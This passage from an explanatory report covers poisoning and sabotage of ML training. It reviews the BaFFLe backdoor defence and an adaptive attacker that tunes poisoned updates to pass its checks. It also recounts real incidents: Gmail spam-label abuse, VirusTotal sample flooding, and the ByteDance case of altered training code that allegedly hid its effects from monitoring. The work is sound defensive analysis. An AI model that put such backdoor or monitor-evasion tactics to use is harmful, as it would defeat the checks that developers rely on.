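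BaFFLe also works best on a mature model. Early in training, honest updates change the errors so much that the check would reject many of them. In one experiment, the researchers switched it on only after about 500 rounds. Two attacks before then went unchecked, but on CIFAR-10 their backdoors faded within about a round. Once it was on, BaFFLe caught all but one of the later attacks.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the defence worked. This attacker adjusted each poisoned update until its errors on their own pictures passed the same check, but could not see anyone else's pictures. When only the server checked the updates, it missed a third of these attacks in two of the three ways of dividing the data between server and clients. When only the clients checked, they missed 11% in one of the three. The clients and server together missed none.

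These rates suggest only about nine attacks per setting, and zero misses in nine attempts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 28%. The defence also depends on the attacker lacking data similar to the other clients' data. It can tolerate at most three dishonest voters out of ten, because some honest clients also vote the wrong way.

The attacks in these experiments replaced the model in a single round. An attacker who controls clients over many rounds might introduce the backdoor gradually, keeping each change close to normal. The clients would then judge each new update against a history that included the poisoned updates they had already accepted.

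## How known poisoning and sabotage were discovered

In the experiments described so far, the researchers planted the poison themselves and knew where to look for it. In a real incident, somebody has to notice a problem and then work out that a person caused it. Few published cases include an account of how this happened. Where there is one, the decisive evidence was usually an odd file or altered software. Loss spikes are reported in only one of these cases, and the engineers who saw them took them for ordinary faults.

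### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that a message marked as spam is legitimate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers who abused this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

The spammers corrupted the labels without changing the messages. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, doesn't explain how the company noticed the attempts or whether any of them got spam past the filter. He doesn't list monitoring the training loss among his recommended defences, which are to limit how much training data can come from a small group of users, compare each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and release the new one only if it correctly classifies a curated "golden" set of messages.

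A golden set is necessary because an ordinary validation set may contain the same false labels as the training data. Suppose a validation set has 10,000 messages, including 200 spam messages that the attackers have reported as legitimate. A filter that classifies every message correctly will be marked wrong on those 200 and score 98%. A filter that has learned to let the attackers' spam through can score 100%, so the validation score improves as the attack succeeds.

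The closest these cases come to a frequency is four attempts in a few months. We can infer little from it about how often other kinds of model are attacked, because anyone with enough email accounts can send false reports to a spam filter at almost no cost, and a spammer profits directly if they work.

### Ransomware samples with the same compile time

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files to see how various antivirus products classify them. Developers of malware detectors use these classifications as training labels. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case in which someone flooded VirusTotal with altered files.

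According to the summary in PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that many samples had arrived through the platform within a short time, and that their code was 74% to 98% similar. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that every sample also had the same compile time. Someone had turned one original file into many variants with a tool that automatically rewrites code.

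Most of the variants would not run, according to the copy of the case study in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, but several antivirus vendors began to label them as ransomware. The McAfee researchers found their clues in the files and the pattern of submissions, without looking at any training run. A developer training a detector on these files might have seen nothing unusual in the loss, because near-identical files with the same label are easy to learn.

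A more careful attacker could avoid such an obvious clue. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues showed in an experiment that adding small malicious patterns to harmless programs can make antivirus products label those programs as malware. If the attacker starts with many unrelated programs, the poisoned files need not share a compile time or much code.

### What ByteDance and the court established

In August 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. It confirmed this publicly only in October, after a report circulated on WeChat. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It added that the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models.

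Much of what circulated online about the ByteDance incident is unconfirmed. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that the company called claims of more than 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated. A recording of a supposed confession also appeared online, but it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports that it was called a fake on a GitHub page the same day.

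ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company accused him of altering code to disrupt training, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship pay, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It rejected the larger claim for damages and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

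Tian accepts the award and admits that he acted wrongly, but he denies poisoning anything. In an interview reported by Yang (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, he said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs. On the day the interview appeared, several former colleagues published a much more serious account under their own names. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) compares their version with Tian's and with ByteDance's internal notice of November 2024:

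| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Target | A team's research project | One intern's jobs | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku |
| Method | Writing and altering code | Stopping or freezing jobs about five times | Corrupting model inputs and altering training code |

Stopping a job wastes time, but engineers can normally resume from a checkpoint with the weights intact. So if Tian's account is complete, his actions probably caused no loss spikes. The finding of breach of contract doesn't by itself show that he corrupted data or damaged a model.

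### The loss spikes in the colleagues' account

Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes the colleagues' technical report in more detail. The report is one side's account, and Tian had not responded to the new details when the article appeared. iFeng checked the backgrounds of three of the named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. This supports the document's authenticity, though not every accusation in it.

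The first project, LlamaGen, generated images from text and used fewer than 100 GPUs. In March 2024 its training began to fail. The images turned into blotches of colour and noise, and a standard measure of image quality, on which lower is better, rose above 80. The project's leader spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage system. Training recovered after he cleared his cached files, downloaded the original model weights again and restricted access to them, but he still thought the storage had been at fault. Months later, the team found code that it says had added noise to the model's inputs.

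According to one of the two Huxiu articles, the noise was added to the stored text features, the numerical summaries of the captions that the image model trained on. According to the other, it was added to the weights of the network that produced those summaries. Noise in the stored features would count as data poisoning in the strict sense. Either way, the fault showed up in a measure of validation quality, without a reported loss spike, and the measure did not indicate that a person was responsible.

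Goku was a much larger video-generation project. According to the colleagues, its training at first broke down every two or three days, and later each restart lasted only two or three hours. The loss spiked frequently, and the team repeatedly had to discard checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts around the clock and met twice a day to hand over.

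They suspected faults in the network between machines and in the precision of PyTorch, their training library. This was reasonable, because one machine in a hundred would produce abnormal values but pass its tests when they isolated it. Spikes are also common in ordinary runs, as the K2 team's 977 episodes show.

On the morning of 30 July, an engineer inspecting a machine that had repeatedly malfunctioned noticed that someone had altered its copy of PyTorch. The login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it, and Tian said he had logged in to study the code. The next day the team searched his directory, where it says it found programs that could interfere with weight updates, data order and communication between machines while hiding some of the effects from monitoring software.

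The spikes led the engineers to examine the machines more closely, but the evidence of sabotage came from the altered library and the login records, after more than two months of debugging. iFeng describes the discovery as accidental. The colleagues also say that Tian attended the debugging meetings, so he could have known what the team planned to check next.

Altered software on one machine is easy to confuse with a faulty chip because both failures disappear when engineers move the job to other machines. To tell them apart, engineers can reinstall the software from a trusted copy on the same machine and repeat the run. If the failure stops, they should compare the old files with the originals before deleting them.

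### Deciding what to count

The number of known incidents depends partly on what counts as one. Gradient Flow describes poisoning as something seen "many times in the wild" and gives the example of Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to produce racist messages. Anyone who read the messages could see the problem without looking at a training curve.

Bursztein also includes a 2017 campaign in which users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings. Those ratings could lower the app's ranking whether or not any model trained on them. A narrow definition of data poisoning might exclude both this campaign and the alleged changes to Goku's training code.

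In a Beijing case that became public in August 2026, an engineer destroyed training data rather than poisoning it. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that he deleted 89 terabytes of his company's files, including training material and models for generating 3D graphics. Maintenance staff noticed and stopped the deletion after 17 hours. The engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. Prosecutors described it as the city's first criminal case involving damage to an AI model.

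### Undetected and undisclosed incidents

The Beijing case became widely known almost two years after the engineer started the deletion in September 2024. ByteDance confirmed its case about two months after dismissing the intern, and only once rumours had spread. A company that finds poisoned data before releasing a model may have no reason to tell anyone. Other companies may never find the poisoned data in their training sets, especially if it planted a backdoor.

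Both undetected and undisclosed incidents make the known total too low. However, they can have opposite effects on how useful loss monitoring appears. Poison that disturbs the curve is easier to find, so discovered cases will include too many of that kind. But if engineers see a spike, remove the bad data and carry on, the incident may stay private. Cases that outsiders discover, as McAfee did with VirusTotal, are more likely to become public. An invented example shows how far this could distort the record:

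| | Curve disturbed | Curve unchanged | Share disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poisoned runs | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Discovered | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Published | 2 | 3 | 40% |

Someone who knew only the five published cases would think poisoning disturbs the curve twice as often as it does. If the companies had also kept the other two spikes private, the same person would conclude that poisoning never disturbs the curve. Real cases are too few and too different to show which bias is stronger.

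Anonymous surveys of practitioners can uncover incidents that companies keep private, but they rely on what people noticed and how they interpreted it. A respondent might mistake accidental label errors for an attack, or report no poisoning because they didn't know their dataset contained a backdoor. People who have experienced an attack may also be more willing to answer than others, or their employers may forbid them to. If two of 100 randomly chosen practitioners reported poisoning, sampling error alone would leave a plausible range of about 0.2% to 7% for the true share who would report it. Even an accurate survey would only give the share of people or companies affected, while an investigator with a suspicious loss or validation curve needs the rate per training run.

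The earlier Bayes calculation used an invented 1% base rate, and these incidents aren't enough to estimate a real one. They are a few known cases, with no count of the training runs in which poisoning could have occurred or of the loss spikes that engineers later traced to poisoned data.

An absence of reports is also very different from a measured rate of zero. Suppose investigators examine $n$ randomly chosen runs and find no poisoning. If their examination detects a share $d$ of poisoned runs and never raises a false alarm, the highest poisoning rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is approximately

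$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If a perfect examination of 300 runs found no poisoning, the poisoning rate could still be as high as 1%. If the examination catches only one in ten poisoned runs, the rate could be as high as 10%. When developers have never reported poisoning in their models, nobody knows how many runs anyone examined or how much poisoning the checks would have caught, so the lack of reports gives no useful upper limit on the rate.
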